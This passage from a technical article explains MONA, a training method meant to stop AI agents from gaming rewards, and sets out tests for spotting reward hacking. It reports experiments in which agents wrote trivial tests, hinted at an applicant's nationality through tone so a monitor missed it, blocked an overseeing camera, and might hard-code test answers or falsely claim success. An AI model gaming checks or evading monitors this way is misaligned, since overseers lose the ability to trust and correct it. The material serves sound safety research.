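In the lamp example, the overseer would disapprove of opening the newer order. The judge's later mistake couldn't reinforce that step, because MONA does not pass the final reward back to earlier steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognizes the value of each step.

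Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary training on three small tasks. Both methods received the same rewards.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | The agent wrote valid but trivial tests, which poor code could pass | The agent scored lower on the training reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests |
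| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the new text | The agent hinted at nationality in the rewritten text | Nationality did not affect the decisions |
| Push one box into a hole on a grid, watched by a camera that ends the task | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box |

By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision in the loan data, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor did not detect this. The result held across five random seeds, and the programming result held across ten.

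Keeping the outcome from the overseer proved essential. In one variation, a frozen model made the loan decision from the agent's text, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the tone.

Most methods for crediting steps in interface agents would therefore not qualify as MONA. GiGPO scores a step by how the attempt ended, and StainFlow's verifier uses later screens. PRO-CUA comes much closer because its judge scores proposed actions before the agent carries them out, and no later result changes the score. PRO-CUA's published comparisons measure success but not resistance to gaming.

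MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An interface agent could likewise earn an undeserved reward by ending with a false claim of success. The overseer therefore has to judge each step reliably, which is easier when the steps are small.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a useful strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. If the overseer looks for cookie settings in the wrong place, as Shang and colleagues' judge did, an agent with a success reward might still find the right page by chance and learn to return to it. Under MONA, the agent would keep earning approval for going to the wrong page.

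A developer can compromise by passing rewards back a limited number of steps. In the grid task, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but when the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera again. Even with very noisy approval, the agent performed well without gaming the reward at some intermediate horizons.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems, preferring to monitor agents and correct faulty rewards. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the case for MONA may now be stronger. But two of the three experiments had only two steps per task, the third used a simple grid, and none involved a graphical interface, so we don't know how much performance an interface agent would lose with MONA.

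### Tests for a reward

Developers can find many of these faults by testing a reward before a long training run. They can start by collecting attempts that a reliable script or a person has judged as successes or failures, then measuring how closely the reward tracks success. They should compare attempts within each task, as GRPO does, because easy tasks with high rewards and high success rates can otherwise make a poor reward look informative.

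Across the eight lamp attempts, the milestone total has a correlation of 0.79 with success, but this was measured only on the agent that produced those attempts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a starting policy, but training on the proxy makes that policy worse.

The agent could game these milestones by learning always to stop without saving. Its average milestone total would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 while its success rate fell from 25% to zero. Developers therefore need to repeat the test on new attempts during training. If the reward keeps rising while true success stalls or falls, the agent may be gaming it.

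Correlations can also hide rare loopholes, so it helps to read the failed attempts with the highest rewards. In the lamp group, these are attempt 3, which never saved the address, and attempt 6, which saved a wrong postcode. Both get a positive advantage from their milestone totals, so training would reinforce them.

The successful attempts with the lowest rewards are just as informative, because they show which valid solutions earn little or no reward. Checking them in Wang and colleagues' single-path run would have turned up 267 successes with no reward. A person or an independent script should decide which attempts succeeded, since a judge that helped set the reward may repeat its own mistakes.

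A third test is to remove one reward term at a time, retrain the agent, and measure true success and side effects. In a simple case, *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) reports that finer-grained click rewards performed about as well as simply checking whether the click landed in the box, so its developers kept that check, along with a format term. Removal can also show that a term does something different from what its name suggests, as with the argument safety term in RUBAS.

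When reward terms overlap, removing one might change little because another still rewards the same action, as with a success reward and a milestone for saving the correct address. Testing a term alone doesn't show what it adds to the others. GUI-G1's box term helped when the model also earned rewards for hits and overlap, but was useless without them. Confirming small differences also requires several training runs, because scores vary with the random seed.

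Random rewards are a useful control, because if a model improves as much when trained on random rewards as with a new reward term, the improvement must come from another part of the training. *GUI-G²* reports this test with random numbers between 0 and 1 and with random 0s and 1s. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell progressively in both cases.
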